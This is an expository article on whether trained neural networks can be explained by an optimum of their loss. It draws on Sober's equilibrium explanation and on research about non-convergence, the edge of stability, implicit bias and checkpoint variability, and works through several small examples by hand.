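# Non-convergence, the edge of stability and early stopping as problems for explaining neural networks by an optimum

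## What it means to explain a trained network by an optimum

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A small network has thousands of them, and a large language model has many billions. Training starts with random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts its data. Researchers often explain a trained network's behavior by citing the optimum of some objective that training was heading toward, and leave out the steps it took. Such an explanation by optimum might say that the network gives its answers because those answers minimize the loss, or because its weights lie at a minimum with some special shape.

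Explaining a trained network by an optimum is appealing because researchers can sometimes work out a minimum on paper, whereas nobody can keep track of a training run that may take a million steps, each depending on the one before. But many runs never settle at a minimum. Some bounce back and forth across a valley in the loss, at a steepness set by the step size. Some end because the computing budget has run out, and others keep moving through regions where the loss is flat. Whether explanations by optimum still hold for these networks depends on what the explanations claim.

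### How training works

Write w for the full list of weights and L(w) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and taken together these slopes give the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent, the simplest training method, moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

w_next = w − η∇L(w)

The factor η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. If every step uses the whole dataset, the method is full-batch gradient descent. This takes too much computation on large datasets, so in practice each step estimates the gradient from a minibatch, a small random sample of the data. A different sample would have produced a slightly different step. Developers usually train language models with an adaptive optimizer such as AdamW, which also rescales the step separately for each weight. A checkpoint is the set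 of weights saved at one moment of a training run. The "trained model" that people study or release is a checkpoint, normally the last one or close to it.

A stationary point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero. Full-batch gradient descent started exactly there would stay there. Determining what kind of stationary point it is requires the Hessian, the square matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The Hessian's eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along them. An eigenvalue is positive if the loss bends upward in that direction, negative if it bends downward, and zero if it is flat to second order. At a minimum, no nearby setting has a lower loss, so no eigenvalue can be negative. A saddle is a stationary point from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

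The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is called the sharpness. *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024) gives the usual reason for tracking it, which is that it limits the learning rate. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is below 1, the weights approach the bottom from one side. If it is between 1 and 2, they cross the valley at each step but land closer to the bottom, and if it is above 2, they land farther away. The weights therefore approach the bottom only if the curvature is below 2/η, at least while a parabola describes the valley well.

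### Equilibrium explanation

The standard treatment of this kind of explanation in philosophy of science is Sober's *Equilibrium explanation* (1983). Its main example is the biologist R. A. Fisher's account of why human populations contain about as many men as women.

The textbook chapter *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* gives a simplified, three-generation version of Fisher's argument. If the middle generation has m males and f females, who together have N children, then the average male has N/m children and the average female N/f, because every child has one father and one mother. With 600 males, 400 females and 1,200 children, the average male has two children and the average female three. Parents with an inherited tendency to produce daughters will therefore have more grandchildren than other parents, so the tendency will spread and the surplus of males will shrink. If there is a surplus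 of females, a tendency to produce sons will spread instead. When the numbers are equal, no parent gains by favouring either sex. Hamilton (1967) pointed out that the argument still holds under polygamy, because it concerns averages and so isn't affected if some males have many children and others none.

Fisher explains the sex ratio without tracing its history, such as how the ratio in the year 1000 produced the one in 1100. Sober took this to mark a distinct kind of explanation. A causal explanation shows how the outcome in fact came about, while an equilibrium explanation shows that it would have come about "regardless of which of a variety of causal scenarios actually transpired". Fisher's explanation has to exclude only starting populations that are entirely of one sex.

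Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, disputes that this makes the explanation non-causal. Skow argues that the reason for today's ratio is an ordinary cause, that the past ratio was never extreme. On this view, Fisher's conditional statements answer the further question of why that fact should be enough. The dispute matters little for networks, because both readings assume that the population has had time to reach equal numbers.

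*Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* makes this condition part of the definition. Its example is a cup of coffee that is at the temperature of the office because it has been standing there for hours. The office temperature determines the equilibrium, but it explains the coffee's temperature only if the coffee has had time to reach that equilibrium, since coffee poured five minutes ago in the same office is still hot.

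A second gap is that an equilibrium need not be the optimum of the objective one has in mind. Sober's *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern* explains that a group of animals would multiply fastest with far more females than males. Selection among individuals who mate at random does not produce that ratio, so someone who calculated the optimum for the group would predict the wrong sex ratio. Selection does not necessarily produce equal numbers either. Fisher's equilibrium is equal total parental expenditure on the two sexes, so if sons die more often while still dependent, and on average receive less of it, more sons than daughters will be born.

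Explanations by optimum in biology therefore carry an extra assumption. According to *Optimality Explanations* (Rice, 2012), the model identifies the best available trait, and the explanation then assumes that this trait is the equilibrium of the evolving population. The matching assumption for networks is that training comes to rest at minima of the loss. This is reasonable for full-batch gradient descent with extremely small steps, since the loss falls along the whole path and the weights stop only where the gradient vanishes. The assumption needs evidence for real training, which takes large steps on random samples of data and stops after a limited time.

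### Three versions for networks

People who explain a network by an optimum may be making any of three claims, each of which requires something different to be true of the checkpoint.

An explanation by value holds that the network computes X because X minimizes the loss. Take a language model that assigns a probability p to the word "rain" after a certain phrase, and suppose that in the training data "rain" follows that phrase in a fraction q of cases. The usual loss for such predictions, cross-entropy, charges an average penalty of

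−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

Its derivative with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. If the word follows the phrase 30% of the time, the best output is 0.3, and that is the proposed explanation of why the model outputs roughly 0.3. The explanation applies to any weights that produce the best output. Of the three versions, this is the closest to Fisher's pattern.

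An explanation by location is more specific, because it cites the kind of minimum at which the weights sit. A large network usually has many weight settings that fit the training data equally well, and two of them can behave differently on new data. The best-known explanation of this kind is that a network does well on new data because it lies at a flat minimum, one with low sharpness. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) traces the association to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) and cites later studies that found a correlation between sharpness and performance on new data. A training method called SAM, which penalizes sharpness directly, can improve that performance, and this gives the explanation some experimental support. The usual intuition is that new data shift the valley a little, and a small shift raises the loss less in a wide valley than in a narrow one.

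The third version, explanation by degeneracy, is the claim that among equally good minima, training ends at one where most nearby settings are equally good. For example, a network with more internal units than its task requires might have two solutions. One gives every unit a share of the work, and all the weights must be set with some care. The other multiplies the output of half the units by zero, so the weights feeding into those units can take any values without changing what the network computes. This second solution therefore has far more equally good neighbours. On this account, the trained network uses few units because such solutions take up more room. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, defines "more room" exactly. Sharpness is not a substitute because it measures only the steepest direction, and a minimum can be steep in one direction while a thousand others are flat.

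### A loss with two weights

All three versions can be checked by hand on a loss with two weights, x and y:

L(x, y) = ½(xy − 1)²

Gan interprets a loss that depends only on the product xy as that of a two-layer network with a single neuron, which multiplies its input by x and then by y. Here the input and target are both 1, so the output is xy. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes a line of research on these losses, because they are about the smallest in which large-step training does something interesting.

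The slopes are (xy − 1)y with respect to x and (xy − 1)x with respect to y. Both vanish at the origin, where the loss is ½, and everywhere on the curve xy = 1, where the loss is zero. Differentiating again gives the Hessian:

- second derivative in x: y²
- second derivative in y: x²
- mixed derivative: 2xy − 1

At the origin this matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the origin is a saddle. On the curve the mixed derivative is 1 and the determinant is x²y² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, so the other is x² + y². Every point on the curve is therefore a minimum with sharpness x² + y² and one flat direction, along the curve. Because (x − y)² cannot be negative, the sharpness is at least 2xy = 2, and it equals 2 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

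| Point on the curve | Output xy | Sharpness x² + y² | Learning rate at which 2/η equals the sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, ½) | 1 | 4.25 | 0.47 |
| (4, ¼) | 1 | 16.06 | 0.12 |

The three points compute the same function. Increasing x and shrinking y to match can make the sharpness arbitrarily large, and Gan notes that Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that the same is possible in every network with a certain scaling property (positive homogeneity). This is a problem for the simple form of the flat-minimum explanation, because two networks that compute the same function do equally well on new data, whatever their sharpness. Low sharpness therefore cannot by itself be what makes a network do well, and can at most be correlated with something that does.

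The example also shows that Fisher's pattern fits the three versions unevenly. When the steps are very small, gradient descent on this loss leaves x² − y² unchanged. A run that begins at (2, 1) keeps x² − y² = 3, so it ends on the curve xy = 1 near (1.82, 0.55), with sharpness about 3.6. A run from (4, 1) ends near (3.88, 0.26), with sharpness about 15.1. Both runs end with an output of 1, as does every other run except those that start exactly on the line y = −x, which converge to the saddle. Those exceptions correspond to Fisher's all-male and all-female populations. The output therefore has a good equilibrium explanation, but the position on the curve has none, because explaining it requires citing where the run began. The number of flat directions does not explain the position either, since every point on the curve has exactly one.

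Results about other losses in the family do not automatically carry over to ½(xy − 1)². Gan proves that gradient descent can converge from slightly above the 2/η limit if a certain combination of the loss's second, third and fourth derivatives is positive. As a function of the product xy, this loss has zero third and fourth derivatives, so the combination is zero and the proof does not apply. Gan cites separate proofs for squared losses of this form.

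### The argument against explanation by optimum

The case against these explanations has two premises.

Premise 1: an explanation by optimum holds only if the network is at the optimum, or near it in the respect that matters.

Premise 2: real training runs do not get there, because they oscillate, stop early or drift.

Conclusion: the explanation fails, or someone must change it.

The qualification in Premise 1 matters. Biologists don't require an exact match. Rice discusses a model of mating in dung flies that puts the best duration at 41 minutes, while the flies average 36, and many biologists think the model captures what shaped the behaviour. Philosophers dispute whether an optimality model has to describe the actual process at all, and some would loosen the premise further. For networks, the respect in which the match must hold depends on the version of the explanation. At the point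 (2, 0.52) in the two-weight example, the output is 1.04 and the loss is 0.0008, so an explanation of the output by value works. An explanation by location which claimed that the network sits at the flattest minimum would be badly wrong, because the sharpness at this point is about 4.3, compared with 2 at the flattest minimum.

The first evidence for Premise 2 is oscillation. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that in full-batch training the sharpness tends to climb to about 2/η and hover there, while the loss rises and falls from step to step but decreases over longer stretches. In the two-weight example, a learning rate of 0.5 makes this limit 4, so a run cannot settle at (2, ½), where the loss is zero but the sharpness is 4.25. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026), Cai, Huang and colleagues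 measured curvature while pretraining language models with up to 787 million weights. They found this kind of instability in many but not all settings, and negative curvature throughout.

A point with negative curvature is not a minimum, but it can be very close to one. At (2, 0.52), the smaller eigenvalue of the Hessian is about −0.02, so the point is not a minimum, but the curve of minima passes within about 0.02 of it. The finding by Cai and colleagues therefore supports Premise 2 if the premise means that networks are not exactly at a minimum. Showing that they are far from one in a way that would undermine a particular explanation takes more evidence.

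Stopping early can make the explanation by value fail, whereas a small oscillation would leave it nearly intact. If the two-weight example starts at (2, 1) with a learning rate of 0.1, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.135 after one step and to 0.046 after two. If the budget allows only two steps, the network outputs 1.30, and the fact that an output of 1 would minimize the loss does not explain why.

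If something other than the slope of the loss, such as minibatch noise, pushes the weights along a curve of minima, the loss and the network's output stay the same while the sharpness changes, perhaps by a large factor. An explanation of the network's behaviour on the training data would still hold, but one that cited the flatness of its minimum would be true of some checkpoints and false of others from the same run.

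Weights that never stop moving can still reach an equilibrium, because an equilibrium can be a stable pattern of movement as well as a point. In such a pattern, the weights are in each region of weight space for a fixed fraction of the time. If many different starting points lead to the same pattern, Sober's form of explanation applies to that pattern rather than to a minimum.

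## What can converge in training and what does not

Things other than a stable pattern of movement can also settle during a training run. A sequence converges if it gets as close as you like to a single value and stays that close. In training, this could be a sequence of weight settings, directions, losses or distributions, and any of these can converge while others do not. In the table, the gradient norm ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient.

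| What converges | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The loss and the predictions converge | The gradient is zero, if the learning rate shrinks |
| The direction of the weights, w/‖w‖ | In a linear classifier, the chosen labels stop changing | The weights or the predicted probabilities converge |
| The gradient norm, to zero | Full-batch steps become tiny | The weights converge, or the loss is low |
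| The loss | With small full-batch steps, the gradient norm goes to zero | The predictions converge |
| The predictions | The loss converges | The weights converge |
| The distribution of the weights over time | Long-run averages of the loss and gradient norm converge | Anything about a single checkpoint |

If the weights converge under full-batch gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, they converge to a stationary point, since anywhere else the next step would move them. A shrinking learning rate removes this guarantee. Suppose it starts at 0.1 and halves at every step. The learning rates then add up to 0.2, so if the gradient norm never exceeds 10, the weights can travel a distance of at most 2, however far away the nearest minimum is. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, note that a rapidly vanishing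 learning rate forces the weights to converge to arbitrary points, whatever the loss there. Real schedules reduce the learning rate more slowly than this, but many do reduce it, so weights that have almost stopped moving are weak evidence that training has reached a minimum.

A loss that levels off is stronger evidence, provided the steps are small. If the curvature never exceeds M and η is below 2/M, each full-batch step lowers the loss by at least η(1 − ηM/2)‖∇L‖². If the loss also cannot go below zero, these decreases have a finite sum, so the gradient norm must shrink to zero. At η = 2/M the guaranteed decrease is zero and the argument fails. For example, L(w) = ½w² has curvature 1, and with a learning rate of 2 each step turns w into w − 2w = −w. A run that starts at w = 1 alternates between 1 and −1 forever, while the loss stays at ½ and the gradient norm stays at 1.

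### A loss without a minimum

Sometimes there is no minimum to reach. In the earlier "rain" example, the best output is 0.3, which finite weights can produce. If "rain" always follows the phrase, the best output is 1. A network computes its probabilities from scores, using a formula that gives exactly 1 only when a score is infinite, so no finite weights can produce that output.

The loss, the gradient and the prediction can all converge in training while the weight does not. For example, with a single weight w and an output probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)), the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−w)). Its slope is −1/(1 + e^w), which is negative for every w, so gradient descent increases w without limit, though ever more slowly. With a learning rate of 1, w is about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million, while the loss falls from about 0.001 to 0.000001.

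Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens with many weights. They studied linear classifiers on separable data, meaning that some setting of the weights puts every training example on the correct side of the boundary. Moving further in the direction of such a setting raises the score of every example and so lowers the loss. The slope in that direction is never zero, so no finite stationary point exists. They proved that for small enough steps the weights after t steps are

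w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every example a score of at least 1, and it points in the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The nearest examples matter most because the loss has an exponential tail. Late in training, an example with a score of 5 pulls on the weights about 150 times as hard as one with a score of 10.

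The direction of the weights therefore converges, but its error shrinks only as 1/log t, so halving the error requires squaring the number of steps. If ŵ has length 1 and ρ is a perpendicular vector of length 1, the weights are about 8° away from the maximum-margin direction after a thousand steps, 4° after a million and 2° after a trillion. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that 1/log t is the best rate a fixed step size can achieve for a large family of such losses. For linear models with an exponential loss, they improved the rate to log t/√t by using larger step sizes that compensate for the vanishing gradient.

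An explanation by optimum can still work here, but it has to cite a different objective. The maximum-margin direction minimizes the length of a vector under a constraint, and neither the length nor the constraint appears in the training loss. The limit doesn't depend on where the run started, or on the step size if that is small enough, so this is a good case of Sober's pattern. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes how the result can explain good performance on new data, because standard bounds favour classifiers with a large margin. As with the hot coffee, the difficulty is that a real run may stop long before it is close to its limit, since the direction converges at a rate of only 1/log t. The optimizer also matters. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, the adaptive optimizer Adam had not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million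 passes through a small dataset, and it seemed to be moving toward a different one.

The theorem covers linear classifiers and some restricted cases of deeper networks. Soudry and colleagues found similar behaviour in an ordinary image classifier trained without weight decay on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures. Between epochs (passes through the data) 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5. On held-out pictures, the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. As the weights grow, the network becomes more confident about every picture, including those it gets wrong, and cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes. Someone who watched only the held-out loss would have stopped training while the error rate was still falling.

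Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step. For plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared length of the weights, and the penalized loss does have a finite minimum. That minimum is generally not in the maximum-margin direction.

### The loss levels off and the gradient does not

In the cases so far, either the gradient went to zero or the step size was deliberately set exactly at the limit. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (2022), Zhang, Li and colleagues studied large networks under standard training. They trained ResNet101, an image classifier with about a hundred layers, on the ImageNet photo collection for 90 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten every 30 epochs. During training they estimated the loss over the whole training set, the norm of its gradient, and the noise, meaning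 how much the gradients of individual examples differ from their average.

Within each 30-epoch stage, the loss levelled off, but the gradient norm stayed roughly constant and the noise grew. Training had stalled at points where the loss still had a clear slope.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three other explanations.

- **The steps were too large or the run too short.** They repeated the training at constant learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The gradient norm went to zero in none of these runs, and smaller learning rates came with larger gradient norms. Since the loss was still falling at the two lower rates, they extended the run at 0.01 to 300 epochs. It made no clear progress after about epoch 50, and the gradient norm did not fall.
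- **The effect is peculiar to ResNet on ImageNet, or to networks with kinks.** ResNet uses a function whose slope jumps at zero, and gradient descent can bounce across such a kink indefinitely. They therefore trained Transformer-XL, a language model that they describe as differentiable, on the Wikipedia text collection WikiText-103. They used four attention layers instead of the usual six, one run with a gradually falling learning rate and three with constant rates between 0.00005 and 0.00025. The effect was even more prominent.
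- **The large gradient is a measurement error.** Estimating a gradient from a sample tends to overstate its norm. On ImageNet the estimate fell from 2.68 to 0.70 as they enlarged the sample, but the last few enlargements barely changed it, and they used samples of 160,000 images for the measurements.

The evidence against measurement error as the cause of non-convergence is convincing. There is also good evidence against large steps as the cause at the learning rates people use, but a far smaller rate and a far longer run might still reach a stationary point, and the 300-epoch test covers only one rate.

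In the same paper, the gradient norm did go to zero when a ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10. That network fitted its training data almost perfectly, unlike the ResNet101 on ImageNet. For an example whose correct label has probability p, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that label's score is −(1 − p), which vanishes as p approaches 1. Once the network fits every example, all the individual gradients vanish, and so does the noise from sampling them.

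Noise alone can keep the gradient from vanishing. A step lowers the loss by about η‖∇L‖² on average, because it goes downhill. The curvature along the step raises it again by about ½ηηCG², where C is that curvature and G² is the average squared length of the minibatch gradient. When the average loss has levelled off, the two effects cancel:

‖∇L‖² ≈ ½ηCG².

Zhang and colleagues derive a relation of this form, without the ½, and call their argument heuristic. As long as gradients differ between minibatches and the curvature along the steps is positive, the right-hand side is positive and the gradient cannot average zero. The relation also accounts for the familiar drop in loss after a cut in the learning rate. The downhill effect shrinks in proportion to η, while the curvature effect shrinks in proportion to η². Zhang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently smaller step lowers the expected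 loss, but only for one step, since the curvature may rise afterwards.

A gradient norm that stays above zero, like negative curvature, does not show that the weights are far from a minimum. A gradient norm of 0.7 means the bottom is 0.007 away in a valley with curvature 100, but 7 away in a valley with curvature 0.1.

### Converging to a pattern

To show how a loss can level off without the weights settling, Zhang and colleagues ran gradient descent on a function of two variables:

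f(θ₁, θ₂) = 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂.

Its curvature never exceeds 100, so the small-step guarantee holds for learning rates below 2/100 = 0.02. One of its minima is at (−π/2, π/2), where f = −100. Let a and b be the distances of θ₁ and θ₂ from that minimum, and set u = a + b and v = a − b. The function is then −50(cos u + cos v), and gradient descent treats u and v separately, by the same rule:

u_next = u − 100η sin u.

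At η = 0.01, each step replaces u with u − sin u. Starting from u = 1, u goes to 0.159, then 0.0007, then almost exactly zero. The weights reach the minimum and the gradient goes to zero.

At η = 0.04 the rule is u − 4 sin u. Close to the minimum, sin u is about u, so each step multiplies u by about −3 and the weights move away from the minimum. This growth can't continue, because the sine is never larger than 1 and so no step can be longer than 4. A run from u = 1 goes to −2.37, 0.44, −1.25, 2.55 and 0.30, and continues in this way. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the last 500 of 2,000 steps jumped among a few small clusters of points. The loss and the gradient norm jumped as well, but their running averages levelled off, with the average gradient norm well above zero.

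Similarly, a smooth loss curve can hide how much single checkpoints differ. Loss curves usually show the minibatch loss averaged over each epoch, while the weights are changing. When Zhang and colleagues instead computed the loss on ImageNet from the weights at the end of each epoch, the curve was much more jagged.

An invariant measure describes such a pattern exactly. It is a probability distribution over weights that a training step leaves unchanged, so if you draw weights from it and take one step, the new weights have the same distribution. For the run that alternates between 1 and −1, the invariant measure gives each point probability ½. Zhang and colleagues propose that training converges to an approximately invariant measure instead of to a point.

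Their main theorem is more limited, since it concerns only the average change in loss per step. When the changes over k steps are added together, the intermediate losses cancel, so the average decrease is the starting loss minus the final loss, divided by k. If the loss always lies between 0 and 10, the average change over 1,000 steps is at most 0.01, however the weights move. The theorem for stochastic gradient descent adds a bound on the effect of random sampling, which shrinks as 1/√k. The proof uses the network's structure only to show that the loss stays bounded, given weight decay and suitable starting weights.

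Two further theorems do not depend on the network's architecture or on gradient descent. One is that any continuous rule that keeps the weights in a bounded region has at least one invariant measure, and the run's distribution approaches such a measure if you look at suitably chosen moments. The other, due to Yoccoz, is that for some rules of this kind the long-run averages never settle. It is unknown whether this can happen under gradient descent.

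The account also doesn't determine how low the loss is or how well the network does on new data, since an invariant measure can be concentrated on a single bad saddle point. A rule can also have more than one invariant measure. In the alternating example, a run that starts at 2 jumps between 2 and −2, so its distribution differs from that of the run that started at 1. Sober's form of explanation needs the outcome to be independent of the starting point, and the existence of an invariant measure doesn't guarantee that.

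### Generalization without convergence

Chandramoorthy and colleagues look for losses that don't depend on where training starts, because they don't expect the weights to have this independence. They trained VGG16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 from four starting points at a constant learning rate of 0.01. The four runs moved through different parts of weight space, but their test accuracies settled into the same distribution. They therefore assume that for every example z, the average loss over an infinitely long run, ⟨ℓ_z⟩, doesn't depend on the starting point.

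Their theory then asks how much these averages depend on the training data. Change one of the n training examples and train again. The stability coefficient β is the largest resulting change in ⟨ℓ_z⟩ for any example z and any such pair of training sets. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + β + 2(nβ + B)√(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

where R is the average loss on new data, R̂ the average loss on the training data, and B the largest possible loss. Take n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and a loss that never exceeds 1. If β is 1/n, the bound allows a gap of about 0.024 between training data and new data. If β is 1/√n, it allows a gap of about 2.7, which is useless for a loss of at most 1. The theorem is therefore informative only for very stable training.

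Measuring β directly is impractical because it requires a search over all pairs of training sets. Chandramoorthy and colleagues prove that β is smaller when the loss settles faster into its long-run distribution. They estimate that speed from the autocorrelation of the test loss, which measures how closely the loss tracks its own value some epochs earlier. In ResNet18 runs with between 0% and 50% of the labels corrupted, ranking the cases by autocorrelation gave the same order as ranking them by the gap between training and test loss. They call this a rough heuristic, and the comparison varies only the corruption of labels in one dataset. The work does show that an explanation of generalization need not mention a minimum, but it explains an average over a run, whereas people use a single checkpoint.

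### Late checkpoints of large runs

Many gradient norms are available from recent language-model runs, but most are for minibatch gradients, which are hard to interpret because they include sampling noise. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) provides the full record of a run that trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens (word fragments) over 80,957 steps. The median gradient norm after the warm-up was 0.128. This number alone does not show how steep the full loss is, because if it were all sampling noise, quadrupling the batch would halve it. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why large batches keep the gradient small relative to the weights.

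The norm can even rise for reasons that have little to do with minima. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, reports a 120-million-weight language model whose gradient norm more than doubled late in training. In layers followed by normalization, rescaling the weights leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient g is at right angles to the weights. By Pythagoras, each step of stochastic gradient descent adds η²‖g‖² to their squared length, while weight decay with coefficient c removes about 2ηc‖w‖². The two balance when

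‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2c/η).

If the learning rate falls to a quarter of its value, this ratio doubles. When Defazio lowered the weight decay along with the learning rate, most of the increase disappeared and the model reached a lower loss. He argues that the gradient norms in such runs are mostly noise and that nobody should expect them to vanish, even near a minimum.

In the training run recorded by Donaghy and colleagues, parts of the network also settled at different times. The query and key matrices, which determine where the model attends, stopped growing in norm after 120 to 180 billion tokens. The input embedding was nearly frozen after about 250 billion, but the norms of the value matrices grew until the end. Loss on a fixed held-out set was still falling, from 2.65 to 2.58, while the average training loss appeared to plateau, at 2.56 after 150 billion tokens and 2.60 at the end. Donaghy and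 colleagues attribute the ups and downs in training loss to the changing mix of data.

Predictions can keep changing when the average score is steady. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that the accuracy of models with about a billion weights on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied by up to 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints. Changes on single questions can be much larger, because gains and losses cancel in the average. *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025) compares two late checkpoints of a model that writes hardware code. Although the learning rate was low and the training loss was falling steadily, the success rate changed markedly on nearly 15% of the problems, with as many getting better as worse. Random sampling of answers may explain part of these changes.

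Separate training runs also differ more in their individual predictions than in their overall accuracy. Across nine chemistry datasets, *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports that models trained on different resamples of the same data differed in accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 points but disagreed on 8% to 22% of individual predictions. An explanation by value may therefore account for a model's overall accuracy but not for its answer to a particular question.

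Developers sometimes make use of the fluctuation. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two reinforcement-learning runs whose checkpoints passed between 14 and 19 of the 19 cases in a small test. The developers evaluated many neighbouring checkpoints and shipped the highest-scoring one from each run, at steps 690 and 590. Their selection made these models optimal in a sense, but the training had not converged there.

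## The edge of stability

In the last section's simplest example, the weight alternated between 1 and −1 forever because the learning rate was exactly at the limit for that curvature. Full-batch training of neural networks tends to reach the same limit even when nobody chooses the learning rate to match, because the sharpness changes during training until it is near 2/η. It then stays near that value, often for most of the remaining run. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the weights swing from side to side, and the loss falls over many steps but not at every step.

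### The limit

In a valley with loss ½Sx², the slope is Sx, so each step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS, and the swings grow if S is above 2/η. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. If S is 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9, and fifty steps shrink a swing to about half a percent of its size. If S is 210, the factor is −1.1, and fifty steps make the swing about 117 times larger. With many weights, the same rule holds separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so too much curvature in a single direction is enough to make the run unstable.

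*Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Ahn, Zhang and Sra, 2022) proves that, under mild conditions, gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η cannot converge to a stationary point whose sharpness is above 2/η, except from starting points that a random start has zero probability of hitting. The learning rate therefore determines which minima the theorem rules out as endpoints.

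Sometimes there is no suitable stationary point. In layers followed by normalization, the gradient of the data loss is, as described earlier, at right angles to the weights, while the gradient of a weight-decay penalty points straight along them. Ahn and colleagues show that the penalized loss therefore has no stationary point unless all those weights are zero, because two nonzero vectors at right angles cannot cancel. In practice, developers add a small constant ε to the normalization to avoid dividing by zero. This creates stationary points, but their sharpness is on the order of 1/ε, far too high for any ordinary learning rate.

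### The observed cycle

A run that starts below the limit can still reach it, because the sharpness changes during training. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* reports that gradient descent has an overwhelming tendency to raise the sharpness as long as it is below 2/η, an effect the paper calls progressive sharpening. This happens even under gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow, the sharpness of a VGG image classifier on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 to stay under the limit at that peak. The effect is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks.

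Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe what happens when the sharpness reaches the limit. Their main example is a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The run then went through a cycle:

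1. The sharpness rose past 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, a little farther each time.
2. The swings became large enough to push the loss up.
3. The sharpness dropped quickly to below 200.
4. The swings shrank, the loss went back to falling, and the sharpness started to rise again.

The formula for a parabola predicts the growing swings in the first stage and the shrinking swings in the last, but not the drop in curvature between them, because a parabola has the same curvature everywhere. The cycle repeated for the rest of training. Around step 3,600 a second eigenvalue reached 200, and after that the weights swung along two directions at once.

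An experiment in the 2021 paper shows that the learning rate limits the sharpness. A small fully connected network trained with η = 2/200 until its sharpness hovered at 200. At step 6,000, the experimenters cut the learning rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started to rise and stopped only when it reached the new limit of 300.

A small enough learning rate avoids the regime but slows training. With cross-entropy loss, the small network needed 3,700 steps at a rate low enough to stay below the limit throughout, compared with 1,000 at a higher rate. For standard networks on CIFAR-10, *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* found that every reasonable learning rate led to the edge of stability.

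Runs with cross-entropy loss can also leave the edge of stability after reaching it. For an example whose correct label has probability p, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the label's score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. As the network becomes confident about its training examples, this factor shrinks and the sharpness typically drops near the end of training.

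### Why the sharpness comes back down

Cohen and colleagues credit the explanation of the sudden drop to Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), who called the mechanism self-stabilization. It depends on the curvature of a network's loss varying from place to place.

The simplest case is a valley that gets narrower along its length. Let x be the position across the valley and y the position along it, and let the loss be ½yx², so that y is also the curvature across the valley. The slope in the x direction, yx, has opposite signs on the two walls, so its effects cancel as the weights swing between them. The slope in the y direction, ½x², is positive on both walls, so every step lowers y by ½ηx². The swings therefore carry the weights toward the wider end of the valley, where the curvature is lower.

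The same happens in any smooth loss. Let w̄ be the average position of the weights, u the top eigenvector of the Hessian, and x the current displacement along u. To second order in x, the gradient at the displaced position is

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness increases fastest. The middle term produces the swings. Over many steps x averages to zero and this term disappears. But x² averages to a positive number, the variance σ² of the swings, so

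average gradient ≈ ∇L(w̄) + ½σ²∇S.

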